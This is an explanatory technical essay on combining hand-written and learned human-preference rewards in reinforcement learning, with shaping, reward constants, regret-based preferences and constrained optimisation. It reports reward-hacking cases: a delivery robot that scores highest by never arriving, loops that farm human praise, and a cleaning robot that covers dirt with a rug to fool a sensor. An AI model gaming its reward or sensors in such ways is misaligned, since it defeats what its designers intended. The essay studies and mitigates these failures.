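People's judgements work best for properties they can see in a short clip, such as clearance, smoothness and style. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) asked five volunteers to choose between clips of a robot's behaviour. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower return under the true reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect, even though the screen showed the returns to help with close calls. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) similarly found that robots trained on people's preferences moved more smoothly and took more account of obstacles than a robot trained without them.

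Rare events are harder to learn from clips. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs in one clip in 1,000. A set of 350 comparisons uses at most 700 clips, so there is about a 50% chance that none of them shows it. Choosing varied clips would help, as would deliberately making mistakes in a learned simulator, but both require a person or an agent to have reached the situation first.

Even a perfect rater can't judge a small risk from short clips, which don't show crash rates. A car that crashes every 15 km and one that crashes every million km look the same in almost every two-second clip. If people prefer the faster car, the learned reward may favour the one that crashes more often. Comparing clips is therefore a poor way to set the collision penalties that were far too small in the published driving rewards.

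Some harms also happen outside the clip or to someone other than the rater. The robot may startle the person in the corridor as it passes, but a rater looking down on a simulated building sees only two shapes with a gap between them. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* found that the same person sometimes preferred different trajectories in virtual reality than on a flat screen. A learned reward may therefore depend on the display as well as on what people want.

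Raters aren't always consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined scores that people had given to language models' answers. In one of its two datasets, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points for more than half of the pairs of similar items they rated. In the other, they differed by that much for about a third of the pairs. Some of these differences may be justified, since the items were not identical, and judgements of text may be less stable than judgements of movement. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat one person's labels as a fixed record of what that person wants.

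Labellers disagree more on some questions than on others. In the racing game, the two labellers disagreed on only 2% of the pairs in which at least one clip was unsafe, compared with 23% of the pairs in which both were safe. These figures leave out 210 of the 600 pairs, which one or both labellers had skipped, often because the clips were ambiguous. The agreement on safety is fortunate, because errors there do the most harm. DROPJ still worked well when 60% of the labels for pairs of safe clips were wrong, but it broke down when more than 15% of the safety labels were wrong.

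Collecting more labels reduces random errors but doesn't resolve real differences between people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests that crowd-sourced labels may mix several preferences, which methods designed for a single annotator may struggle to capture. Suppose 60% of people strongly want the delivery robot to take the wide route, and the other 40% just as strongly want it to hurry. The Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, between the two routes. It would fit the same weak preference if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose the wide route 60% of the time.

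## How do shaping terms and a learned human reward affect each other?

Suppose the delivery robot's learned human reward totals +1 on the wide route and −4 on the direct one. If we add this reward to the task reward with weight λ, the wide route scores −12 + λ and the direct route scores −10 − 4λ, so the robot switches to the wide route only when λ is above 0.4. At λ = 0.3, it still passes close to the person, although the raters clearly objected to this.

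### What moves the threshold

The threshold is 2 divided by 5, where 2 is how much higher the task reward is for the direct route and 5 is how much higher the learned reward is for the wide one. Changing either difference changes the threshold, even if the developer leaves λ unchanged.

Hand-written shaping terms can favour one route over another. Suppose 11 of the wide route's 12 steps bring the robot nearer to the destination and 1 takes it further away. A bonus of 0.5 for each step nearer, with no penalty for the step away, adds 5.5 to the wide route's total reward and 5 to the direct route's. A penalty of 0.5 for each turn would favour the direct route if the wide route had four more turns than the direct one.

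| Change to the reward | Task and shaping rewards favour the direct route by | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.4 |
| Potential-based bonus for progress | 2 | 0.4 |
| Bonus for progress, no penalty for steps away | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Penalty for turning | 4 | 0.8 |

A developer might test λ = 0.5, see the robot take the wide route, and later add the turning penalty for a smoother ride. The robot would then pass close to the person again, and the developer could not find the cause by examining the learned reward.

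Normalising rewards to a common scale, often by dividing each by its standard deviation across steps, has a similar effect. Suppose the task reward also includes a penalty for crashes. Neither route involves a crash, but an untrained robot crashes often, so the task reward's standard deviation might be 5 early in training and fall to 1 as the robot improves. If the learned reward's standard deviation stays at 0.5, the threshold for λ rises from 0.04 to 0.2. With λ fixed at 0.1, the wide route is better early in training and the direct route is better later.

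Nayak and colleagues normalised both rewards for their off-road robot before applying weights of 0.1 and 0.2. Another team that copied those weights would get a different balance unless its rewards varied by the same amounts.

Even potential-based shaping can change the threshold if the developer normalises the task reward after adding the shaping terms. These terms cancel over a trip, but they change how much the reward varies from step to step, which changes the number the developer divides by. Fixing the scale of each term before training is safer. Rescaling the finished sum is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

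### A constant that comparisons cannot detect

A learned reward can also be too high or too low by the same amount at every step. If two clips both last 20 steps, adding 1.2 to the reward at every step raises both totals by 24. The difference between the totals stays the same, and so does the Bradley–Terry model's prediction of which clip people will prefer. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't determine this amount.

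An extra 1.2 per step from the learned reward matters when the robot can choose how long its trip lasts. With λ = 1, it outweighs the step cost of 1, so each step adds 0.2 to the score. Ignoring the rest of the learned reward, the direct route now scores 2, the wide route 2.4, and a 500-step wander 100, so the robot scores highest by never arriving. A developer who compared only the two routes would see the wide one ahead and might conclude that the robot had learned to respect the person, when it had only learned that longer trips score higher.

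A negative constant has the opposite effect. Suppose a crash gives a reward of −10 and ends the trip, and the robot can crash after 3 steps. Crashing then totals −13, which is worse than the direct route's −10. With an extra −1 per step, crashing totals −16 and the direct route −20, so the robot does better by crashing.

According to Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, adding a constant to the reward is harmless only when all possible trajectories from each state have the same length. Tasks that never end and tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition, but ordinary tasks that end on success or failure do not.

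A learned constant of 1.2 per step has the same effect on the best policy as a penalty of 118.8 for reaching the destination. This follows from a comparison with potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. With γ = 0.99, giving every ordinary state a potential of −120 adds 1.2 to each ordinary step and 120 to the step that reaches the destination, where the potential must be zero. The learned constant adds only 1.2 to that last step, which is 118.8 less.

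Normalisation can introduce the same fault. The main text of *Residual Reward Models* describes subtracting the average from a hand-written reward and dividing by the standard deviation, but the appendix describes only a division. Either method would be safe in the paper's tabletop tasks because they all last 500 steps. In the delivery task, subtracting the average would turn a reward of −1 at every step into 0, so the reward would no longer favour arriving quickly, or arriving at all.

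There are several partial remedies:

- **Compare trips of different lengths.** An extra 1.2 per step raises the total of a 12-step trip by 2.4 more than that of a 10-step trip, so people's choices between whole trips provide some evidence about the constant.
- **Continue clips past the end.** Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, pad clips that reach the end of a task with further steps whose reward is fixed at zero. If a 20-step clip includes 5 of these, a constant of 1.2 adds 18 to its total instead of 24, which comparisons can detect.
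- **Penalise large rewards.** The regularisation that Nayak and colleagues used makes the learned reward stay near zero on average over the training clips. But suppose half the steps in those clips are good and score +0.6, and half are bad and score −0.6. A trained robot that makes only good steps collects 0.6 every time, and with λ = 2 that is 1.2 per step again.
- **Pay a bonus on arrival.** If the robot earns 0.2 per step and has at most 500 steps, a bonus above 98 makes going straight to the destination better than never arriving. Without discounting, though, the robot does better still by wandering and arriving on the last step. With γ = 0.99, a bonus above 19.8 makes it worth arriving at once, and with γ = 0.9 a bonus above 1.8 is enough.

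Loitering was probably not a problem for the off-road robot, which had a large arrival bonus and, according to Nayak and colleagues, a discount factor (γ) of 0.9. In small grid worlds, padding the clips brought the highest learned value in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues warn that a bias towards or against ending the task often remained.

### Which data can reveal hidden shaping?

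A constant is a simple case of a wider ambiguity, because many reward functions can fit the same human judgements. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much remains undetermined even with unlimited data. The answer depends on the kind of data:

| Data | Can it reveal potential-based shaping? |
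|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who chooses better actions more often | No |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories | Only if the potential differs between starting states |
| Comparisons of fragments of any length | Yes |

For example, the learned reward might subtract 2.5 for each of the delivery robot's two steps close to the person. It might instead subtract 5 when the robot enters the corridor, add the 5 back if it turns round, and subtract nothing for the close steps. The two versions differ by potential-based shaping, with a potential of −5 at the corridor's entrance and −2.5 between the close steps. Both subtract a total of 5 for the direct route, so comparing whole trips from the same start cannot distinguish them.

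The second version may be easier to learn from, because the penalty comes as soon as the robot takes the wrong turning. It is also easier to misread. A developer who looked up the reward for a step where the robot passes close would find no penalty, might conclude that the raters didn't mind close passes, and might add a penalty by hand.

Comparing fragments would settle the matter, since people could judge a close step separately from the entrance to the corridor. However, the theorem assumes that fragments of any length can be compared, including a single step against no step, and that raters make mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Those mistakes are useful because how often people choose one fragment over another shows how large the difference is, while error-free choices would reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when fragment length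 is limited.

Potential-based shaping in a learned reward is harmless as long as the agent learns the best policy for the whole task. A different ambiguity in the learned reward can cause harm when the environment changes. Suppose a robot stepping onto a wet floor lands where it intended 80% of the time and slides the other 20%. A reward of 1 for landing as intended and 0 for sliding averages 0.8, and so does a reward of 0 for landing as intended and 4 for sliding. We can't tell these rewards apart using demonstrations on the wet floor, because both make the step equally valuable. Once the floor is dry and the robot no longer slides, the step is worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second.

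Skalse and colleagues prove that, for data of this kind, the average learned reward for an action can take any value if the action's possible results have changed. This is a reason for caution with robots that learn from demonstrations in a simulator and then work in a real building.

### When people judge decisions instead of outcomes

So far, the examples have assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Now suppose a robot is in a 20-step corridor with its destination at the far end, and it receives a reward of −1 per step. In one clip it takes two steps forward, and in another it takes two steps back. Both clips total −2, so the standard model predicts that people will be evenly divided. But almost everyone would surely prefer the clip in which the robot moves towards its destination.

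Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. If actions have predictable results, then

regret of a clip = V\*(first state) − [rewards in the clip + V\*(last state)]

V\* is the best return available from a state. From the middle of the corridor, where V\* is −10, two steps forward lead to a state where V\* is −8, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. Two steps back lead to a state where V\* is −12, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. Applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the negated regrets gives a 98% chance that people prefer the forward clip. Earlier work by several of the same researchers found that regret described people's choices better than total reward did.

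If people judge this way, a developer who fits a reward in the usual manner actually learns something else. The best fit gives each step its regret with the sign reversed, which is the optimal advantage function:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

In the corridor, the learned reward is 0 for a step forward and −2 for a step back. Shaping the original reward of −1 per step with V\* as the potential gives the same values. The developer set out to learn what people want and has also unintentionally learned the ideal shaping reward for the current task.

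In a test on 100 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues fitted a function to 100,000 error-free artificial preferences based on regret. A Q-learning agent learned faster from the fitted function than from the true reward. This may explain why Christiano and colleagues sometimes got better results from human feedback than from the true reward.

But a fitted function contains errors, which matter most in loops that bring the agent back to the same state. Without discounting, an agent that treats the function as a reward will go round forever if any loop has a positive total. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode, even in a task where it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared such agents with agents that simply took the highest-valued action in each state. The two kinds performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and loops correctly predicted which would do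 better in 73 of those 75.

The fitted function also encodes the route to one destination. Suppose the robot is in the middle of the corridor and its owner moves the destination from the far end to the near end. A reward of −1 per step still works, because it is the same in every direction. The old advantage function gives −2 for each step towards the new destination, a total of −20, and 0 for each step towards the old one. If it also gives 0 for waiting at the old destination, as it would after training on clips padded with zeros, the robot will go there and stay. In the slides, Knox raises the same objection to a hand-written reward of 0 for steps towards a goal and −1 for all others.

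### Praise that a robot can collect twice

People can also give feedback while the robot is moving. Someone who says "good" when it turns the right way probably means that the move was correct, not that the robot should come back and earn the same praise again. But if the developer adds the praise to the reward, the robot may learn to repeat the turn for more praise.

Suppose the robot in the 20-step corridor earns 1 only on arrival, and a person adds 1 for each step forward. Walking straight there earns 21. Stepping forward and back earns 1 for every two steps, without limit, so the robot can earn more by never arriving. The praise was correct every time, but because the person subtracted nothing for steps back, it created a loop like the one in Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle experiment.

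The robot could use the same praise in a different way. In TAMER, a method developed by Knox and Stone, a model learns to predict the person's feedback for each action. Behboudian and colleagues explain that in some versions the prediction influences the agent's choices and is not part of the reward. The robot then picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + λH(s, a)

where Q comes from the task reward alone and H is the predicted feedback. If H is higher for a step forward at every position, this rule moves the robot forward until it arrives. Going back would not help it collect more, because future praise doesn't enter Q. Heuristically accelerated Q-learning works in a similar way but uses a hand-written rule of thumb in place of H.

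The disadvantage is that H covers only the present step, and a person might praise a step that looks sensible but leads to a dead end. Behboudian and colleagues argue that learning the long-term value of following the advice, as their method PIES does, is more general because the agent can then consider later consequences. But long-term value brings back the incentive to go in circles, since repeated praise adds up. PIES removes this incentive only by fading out the advice.

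Feedback can change the task even when it is kept out of the reward. At the fork between the delivery robot's two routes, the Q-value is −12 for the wide route and −10 for the other. If λH favours the wide route by more than 2 and never fades, the robot will always take the wide route. The developer's preference has then changed the robot's final behaviour, just as if it had been in the reward.

### Counting the same thing twice

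Hand-written and learned rewards often score the same behaviour. The off-road robot's hand-written reward included a penalty for coming near obstacles, and the raters preferred trips that kept a safe distance from them. Nayak and colleagues trained the human reward separately and then added it to the hand-written one, so the sum could penalise one close pass twice.

Suppose people think each step close to a person is as bad as 1.5 extra steps of travel. The designer has already included a penalty of 1.5 for each such step, and the learned reward, with λ = 1, subtracts another 1.5. If the direct route takes 10 steps, two of them close to a person, and the wide route takes 15 steps, none of them close, the direct route scores −10 − 6 = −16 and the wide one −15, so the robot takes the wide route. People would count the penalty only once and prefer the direct route, at −13 against −15, so the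 double counting has made the robot more cautious than they wanted.

Adding the task reward to the learned human reward can also make the robot less considerate. In the building where the wide route takes 12 steps, this happens if the designer has written only the −1 per step. People who compare whole trips rate the direct route at −13 and the wide one at −12, so they prefer the wide route by 1 even after accounting for the extra time. Adding the task reward penalises the two extra steps again, so λ, the weight on the learned reward, must be above 2 before the robot takes the route that people prefer.

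Both problems arise because the developer fits the learned reward without regard to what the hand-written reward already contains. *Residual Reward Models* takes a different approach. It fits the learned part so that the sum of both parts predicts people's choices:

total reward = hand-written reward + learned correction

Suppose the hand-written reward subtracts 1 per step and another 0.5 per close step, which gives −11 for the direct route and −12 for the wide one. If 80% of people prefer the wide route, its total reward must be 1.39 higher than the direct route's under the Bradley–Terry model. The hand-written reward is 1 lower for the wide route, so the correction has to make up a difference of 2.39, or about 1.2 for each close step. If the hand-written penalty were larger, the correction would be smaller. The developer no longer has to choose λ, because the comparisons determine the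 size of the correction.

The scale of the hand-written reward still matters. If one route is 10 steps shorter than another, a reward of −1 per step implies that only about 1 person in 22,000 will choose the longer one. If 1 in 10 people choose it, the total reward should favour the shorter route by only 2.2, so the learned correction has to cancel 7.8 of the 10-point difference. *Residual Reward Models* limits the correction to between −1 and 1 per step, so it could not correct a much larger hand-written reward, while a much smaller one would have little effect.

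The method did well in simulated robot experiments, most of which used a program in place of human raters. When the program gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, a robot arm trained with a hand-written starting reward pressed a button successfully in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 16.0% for one trained on preferences alone. When the program was wrong 15% of the time, the success rates were 46.0% and 2.3%. A real robot arm trained in simulation with the method picked up and moved a block in 95% of attempts, but never succeeded when trained on preferences alone.

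Even a hand-written reward with its sign reversed led to 100% success on one task. The correction receives that reward as an input, so it can learn that low values go with preferred behaviour and reverse the sign.

These results show that a hand-written reward helps when comparisons are scarce or unreliable. They provide less evidence about double counting, because the preference-only robots had no hand-written reward and none of the main experiments added a separately fitted human reward to a hand-written one.

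### Correcting only what is wrong

A correction fitted to the total can still change parts of the reward that were already right. If people prefer the wide route, the model could take 5 from the direct route or add 5 to the wide one, and both fit the comparison equally well. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add two terms to the usual loss to guide this choice:

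- If the hand-written reward already ranks two trajectories as people do, the loss penalises any correction to either of them.
- If it ranks them wrongly, the loss penalises a correction to the preferred trajectory, so the model mostly lowers the reward for the rejected one.

This assumes that designers more often reward bad behaviour too highly than reward good behaviour too little. The assumption fits the delivery robot, whose reward is too high for the direct route. Adding no reward to the wide route also avoids making longer trips attractive.

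The two terms can conflict, however. Because the hand-written reward correctly ranks the direct route above a 500-step wander, that comparison discourages any correction to the direct route, but the comparison with the wide route requires one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reduce the weight of both terms during training, so the comparisons eventually determine the correction.

The method also selects which trajectories to compare, pairing those of the newly trained agent with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. If the agent has found a loophole, this comparison is likely to expose it. Comparing two trajectories from the same agent might not, because both could exploit the loophole in the same way.

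Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on three of Pan and colleagues' simulations, including the one where cars block the ramp, and on a small gardening task where standing at a sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered. The new method matched or beat every alternative within the allowed number of comparisons, including the method from *Residual Reward Models*. In every simulation except the traffic one, it was significantly better than each alternative at some stage of training. Replacing its loss with the standard one made the results worse and less stable.

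Each method was run only three times, and a program generated the preferences from the true reward. People who can't see the whole epidemic or traffic simulation would probably give less reliable answers. A repaired reward may also fail under longer training. In the insulin simulation, the patient's results eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward continued beyond the usual length, presumably because the agent had reached behaviour that the comparisons didn't cover.

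### Advice or specification?

How a developer should combine the two rewards depends on whether the human input is advice about how to do a task the developer has already defined correctly, or part of the task's definition.

If a robot is advised to take the left-hand corridor because it's quicker, and the advice is wrong, the robot should eventually ignore it. Behboudian and colleagues say a method for using advice should accept advice in any form, leave the best policy unchanged, and speed up learning when the advice is good. A developer can meet the second requirement by expressing the advice as a potential or by fading it out.

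The rule "don't brush past people" is part of the specification. The robot should follow it even though it makes deliveries slower, so the developer has to let it change the best policy. If the developer treated the rule as advice and converted the raters' dislike of close passes into a potential, the trained robot would still take the direct route. If the developer used a penalty for close passes and faded it out, the robot might keep its distance during training but no longer do so by the time it was delivering parcels.

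A single set of comparisons can contain both kinds of input. One rater may prefer a clip because the robot kept clear of someone, and another because it seemed to be heading the right way. Under the regret model, judgements about progress may make up a large part of the learned reward. Labels for people's reasons, like those Nayak and colleagues collected, could help a developer separate the two kinds of judgement. The developer could then use judgements about progress to build a potential and judgements about clearance to change the task reward.

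Knox recommends that developers report the return both with and without shaping. If human input is part of the specification, both figures should include it. Under the old task reward, which leaves that input out, a robot scores 2 lower after it learns to take the wide route.

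## How can a requirement be enforced outside the reward?

The penalty per close step needed to send the delivery robot along the wide route depends on the other terms in the reward. Instead of choosing a penalty, the developer can specify the result it was meant to produce, such as an average of at most 0.1 close steps per trip. This is a cost limit, and the training algorithm determines how large the penalty has to be to meet it.

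### Letting training find the price

Researchers call a reinforcement learning problem with such limits a constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a cost as well as a reward. Here the cost is 1 for a step close to a person and 0 for any other step. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

expected total cost per trip ≤ d

where d is the limit, 0.1 in this example. The usual method trains the agent on

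reward − p × cost

and adjusts the penalty p, known as a Lagrange multiplier, after each round of training:

p ← max(0, p + η × (average cost − d))

The step size η is a small positive number. The penalty rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while the robot stays below it. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), the penalty changes more slowly than the policy, which gives the agent time to adapt to each new value.

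Suppose p starts at 0, η is 0.1, and in each round the robot finds the better route for the current penalty. It first takes the direct route, whose 2 close steps are 1.9 over the limit, so p rises by 0.19. After six such rounds p is 1.14, the direct route scores −10 − 2.28 = −12.28, and the robot switches to the wide route, which scores −12. The wide route is 0.1 below the limit, so p falls by 0.01 per round. Once p drops below 1, the robot takes the direct route again and p rises by 0.19. Each rise offsets 19 falls, so p stays near 1 and the robot takes the direct route in one round out of 20.

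This is also the best mixture. Taking the direct route on 5% of trips gives 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 close steps on average, and the return is

0.05 × (−10) + 0.95 × (−12) = −11.9

The robot would score −12 if it always took the wide route, and it would break the limit if it took the direct one more often.

No fixed penalty per close step would single out this policy. At a penalty of exactly 1, both routes score −12, so every mixture of them is equally good. At any other penalty, the robot should always take the same route. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent with limits may need to randomise to do as well as possible, which is never necessary without limits. This matters when training stops, because the robot in the simplified run above follows a single route in each round. A developer who keeps only the latest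 policy therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of getting a robot that always passes close to the person.

According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the method reaches the best policy given unlimited data because these problems have no duality gap. To see what this means, take the best score for a given p and add back p × 0.1 for the permitted close steps:

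max(−10 − 2p, −12) + 0.1p

This is lowest at p = 1, where it equals −11.9, the return of the best permitted policy. If the robot had to take the same route every time, its best permitted return would be −12, leaving a gap of 0.1.

The final value of p also measures how much return the robot would gain for each extra close step the limit allowed. If the limit rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the robot could take the direct route on 10% of trips, and its return would rise by 0.1 to −11.8. Each extra close step is therefore worth 1 in return. Economists call this the shadow price of the limit.

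### Why a limit on an average allows violations

Over 1,000 trips, the robot would pass close to someone on about 50. Those people would have the same experience as before, and the average would be low only because the other 950 trips have no close steps. I doubt anyone who complained about the robot would consider this a solution.

A limit of zero would make the robot always take the wide route. A designer who can't rule out every close step can limit the worst trips instead. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes methods that apply to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. If the worst 10% of trips may average at most 0.1 close steps, the robot can take the direct route on at most 0.5% of trips.

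A limit on how often an event may happen is hard to check when the event is rare. A designer could set an acceptable crash rate for a car instead of searching for the enormous collision penalty that would produce it. But at a rate of one crash per million km, the algorithm would encounter only about one crash in 100,000 trips of 10 km.

### Designing speed and safety terms separately

Potential-based shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and doesn't change the costs, so the same policies stay within the limit and the best of them is still the best. With such shaping, the delivery robot's penalty still settles at 1, and the robot still takes the direct route on 5% of trips. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) states this result for constrained problems, relying on the 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell.

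A limit also protects the requirement against shaping that isn't potential-based. Suppose a developer adds a turning penalty that lowers the wide route's score by 2, to −14, while the direct route scores −10 before any penalty for close steps. With a fixed penalty of 1.5 per close step, the direct route would score −13, and the robot would go back to it. With a limit, the multiplier rises to 2 and the robot still takes the direct route on only 5% of trips. The turning penalty could still make the robot choose badly between two routes that both keep clear of people.

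Berducci and Grosu divide requirements into safety, goal and comfort. In one of their examples, a cart has to carry a balanced pole to a target and must tilt the pole to pass under an obstacle hanging above the track. Keeping the pole from falling or hitting the obstacle is a safety requirement, reaching the target is the goal, and keeping the pole nearly upright is comfort. Each safety requirement becomes a limit on how often the cart may violate it. Reaching the target earns the task reward. The potential combines progress towards the target with comfort.

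Berducci and Grosu want comfort wherever it doesn't interfere with safety or arrival, but in this arrangement a potential can't make the cart choose the more comfortable of two equally safe and fast ways under the obstacle. Comfort would need its own term in the task reward or its own limit.

The limit applies to the policy that training eventually produces, and the agent may violate it many times along the way. Berducci and Grosu therefore adopt a new policy only if it passes a statistical test on data recorded with the old one. The test reweights each recorded trip by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to produce it, and then calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

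upper bound = average + t × (standard deviation / √number of trips)

With the usual value of t for 95% confidence, the bound must be no higher than the old policy's estimated cost. In a simple pole-balancing task with a badly chosen learning rate, ordinary training made the cost swing wildly, while updates that had passed the test lowered it fairly steadily. With a good learning rate, ordinary training reached the best policy sooner than training with the test. The test assumes that the averages follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful when violations are rare and the sample is small.

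### Limits in place of tuned weights

Roy and colleagues wanted a video game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They first tried to produce this behaviour with fixed penalties, testing seven sizes for each.

| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
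| Also avoid lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well at the task |
| Also keep energy | 343 | None met all three and did well at the task |

A finer search might have found suitable penalties for all three requirements, but each new requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven.

Roy and colleagues then gave each requirement its own limit and multiplier. The cost at each step was 1 if the unwanted event occurred and 0 otherwise, so the limit was the share of steps on which the event was allowed to occur. A designer can choose "at most 1% of steps in lava" without knowing how the task reward is scaled. When they imposed their requirements one at a time, the agent met each one and still solved the task.

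A limit on the share of steps spent close to people can have its own loophole. Suppose the limit is 1% and the delivery robot earns nothing for being quick. It could take the direct route, where 2 of the 10 steps are close to people, and then wait in an empty room for 190 steps to bring the share down to 1%. A limit on the number of close steps per trip would prevent this, so the designer has to think about what to count and over what period.

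Another option is a fixed penalty on the amount by which the average exceeds the limit. In the delivery example, a penalty proportional to the excess gives exactly the right mixture if its coefficient is above 1. With a penalty of c × excess², the robot still exceeds the limit, because each extra close step adds 1 to its return and its best excess is therefore 1/(2c). With c = 5 it averages 0.2 close steps, twice the limit, and with c = 50 it averages 0.11. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties like this one usually match the limit exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and large coefficients can make training noisier and the agent too cautious.

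### When a fixed penalty is good enough

If the limit is zero, any penalty above 1 makes the delivery robot take the wide route every time, so a designer who picks a large enough penalty needs no multiplier. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on simulated heating and cooling systems in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* The controller had to keep rooms within a comfortable temperature range while using little energy and emitting little carbon. At each step it used a model to predict the temperatures that different settings would produce and chose the best setting, rather than learning by trial and error.

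One version could choose only settings that kept the predicted temperatures in range, when such settings existed. Another could choose any setting but received a penalty for each degree outside the range. The table compares their overall scores, which combined comfort, energy and carbon.

| Penalty weight | Score on 30 training scenarios | Score on 48 new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Same as the strict limit | Same as the strict limit |
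| 10,000 | 0.2% better | 3.9% worse |
| 3,000 | 7.5% worse | 379% worse |

The weight that worked best in the training scenarios was too small for some of the new buildings, where keeping the rooms comfortable cost more. A designer could avoid this by using a very large weight everywhere, but the controller would then behave as if it had a strict limit.

A penalty sometimes works better than a strict limit. The score gave comfort a weight of 0.6, about four times its shadow price of 0.15 on the training scenarios. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores with a weight below 0.15, the penalty did better than the limit, by up to 28%, because the strict version gave up more for comfort than it was worth. A penalty suits requirements that people would willingly relax if meeting them meant giving up too much elsewhere.

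### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) combines potential-based shaping with a cost for cheating. A robot moves around a 5×5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can pick up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts squares that don't look dirty, so it rises by 1 when the robot picks up dirt or covers it. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

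The potential is minus the distance to the robot's next objective, such as the nearest dirt or the bin. The cost is 1 each time the robot covers dirt and 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Every unit of dirt that leaves the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or left in the robot's grip, so

gain in proxy reward = true reward + total cost

If a designer could cap the cost at K in every episode, the true reward would be at least the gain in proxy reward minus K. This bound would hold for each episode, not only on average.

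Osei didn't test such a cap. The experiment fixed the multiplier at 2, which made it an ordinary penalty. Covering dirt then earned 1 − 2 = −1, while picking it up and delivering it earned 1.

| Result of the final policy | No penalty | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units covered | 2 | 0 |
| Units delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

The penalised robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty. Osei writes that the final policy neither hid dirt nor abandoned it, but a total cost of 1 with nothing covered means the robot was still holding one unit at the end. The proxy scores are also inconsistent. Both robots reportedly finished with 23 clean-looking squares, but the grid starts with 20 and the first robot gained only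 2.

The equation is the most useful part of the study, but it holds only because Osei built the environment and knew every way of fooling the sensor. A limit, like a reward, covers only the behaviour that someone has thought to measure. If the robot could also push dirt off the grid, the sensor would no longer detect that dirt, the cost would stay at zero, and the robot would remain within the cap however much it pushed off.

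### Limits that conflict

A designer can set limits that are each reasonable but impossible to meet together. Suppose the delivery robot may average at most 0.1 close steps and 11 total steps per trip. It must take the direct route on at least half its trips to meet the limit on total steps, but on at most 5% to meet the limit on close steps. Both multipliers would keep rising, and the robot could not use their values to determine which limit to give up.

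Roy and colleagues simulated this problem by forbidding an agent to touch the ground for 7.5 million steps of training, then replacing the ban with a limit it could meet. The ordinary multiplier grew so large during the ban that learning collapsed and didn't recover. They prevented this by rescaling the weights on the task and the limits so they always added up to 1.

Limits may stop an agent from learning the task even when it can meet them all at once. Roy and colleagues trained an agent with five limits, and it learned to respect them all but never learned to reach the goal, because almost any attempt broke a limit. They then added a requirement that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and used this requirement's multiplier to increase the weight of the task reward until the agent succeeded. The agent broke some limits early in training but eventually met them all. This works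 only if breaking the limits during training does no harm, as in a game or a simulator.

### Overriding unsafe actions

A filter checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. One kind, called a shield, uses a simplified model of the environment to work out which actions could lead to a forbidden state. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that shields offer strong formal guarantees but can restrict exploration.

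Another kind of filter uses a control barrier function, h(s), which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. Like a potential, it gives each state a number, but it restricts the agent's actions and adds nothing to the reward. For the delivery robot, h could be the distance to the nearest person minus 1 metre, with a rule that h may fall by at most half in each step. At 3 metres h is 2, so after the next step the robot must be at least 2 metres away. After that the limit is 1.5 metres, then 1.25, so the robot can approach but never come within 1 metre. If the policy proposes an action that would break the rule, the filter substitutes the closest permitted action.

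The robot needs to know where the person is, how far its own action will take it and how far the person might move in the meantime. If someone walks towards it faster than it can back away, no action satisfies the rule. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists accurate models and solvable constraints among the requirements for hard safety, and accepts that hard safety brings some excess caution. It recommends such filters where a single violation would be catastrophic, and suggests using softer penalties during training and a filter in operation.

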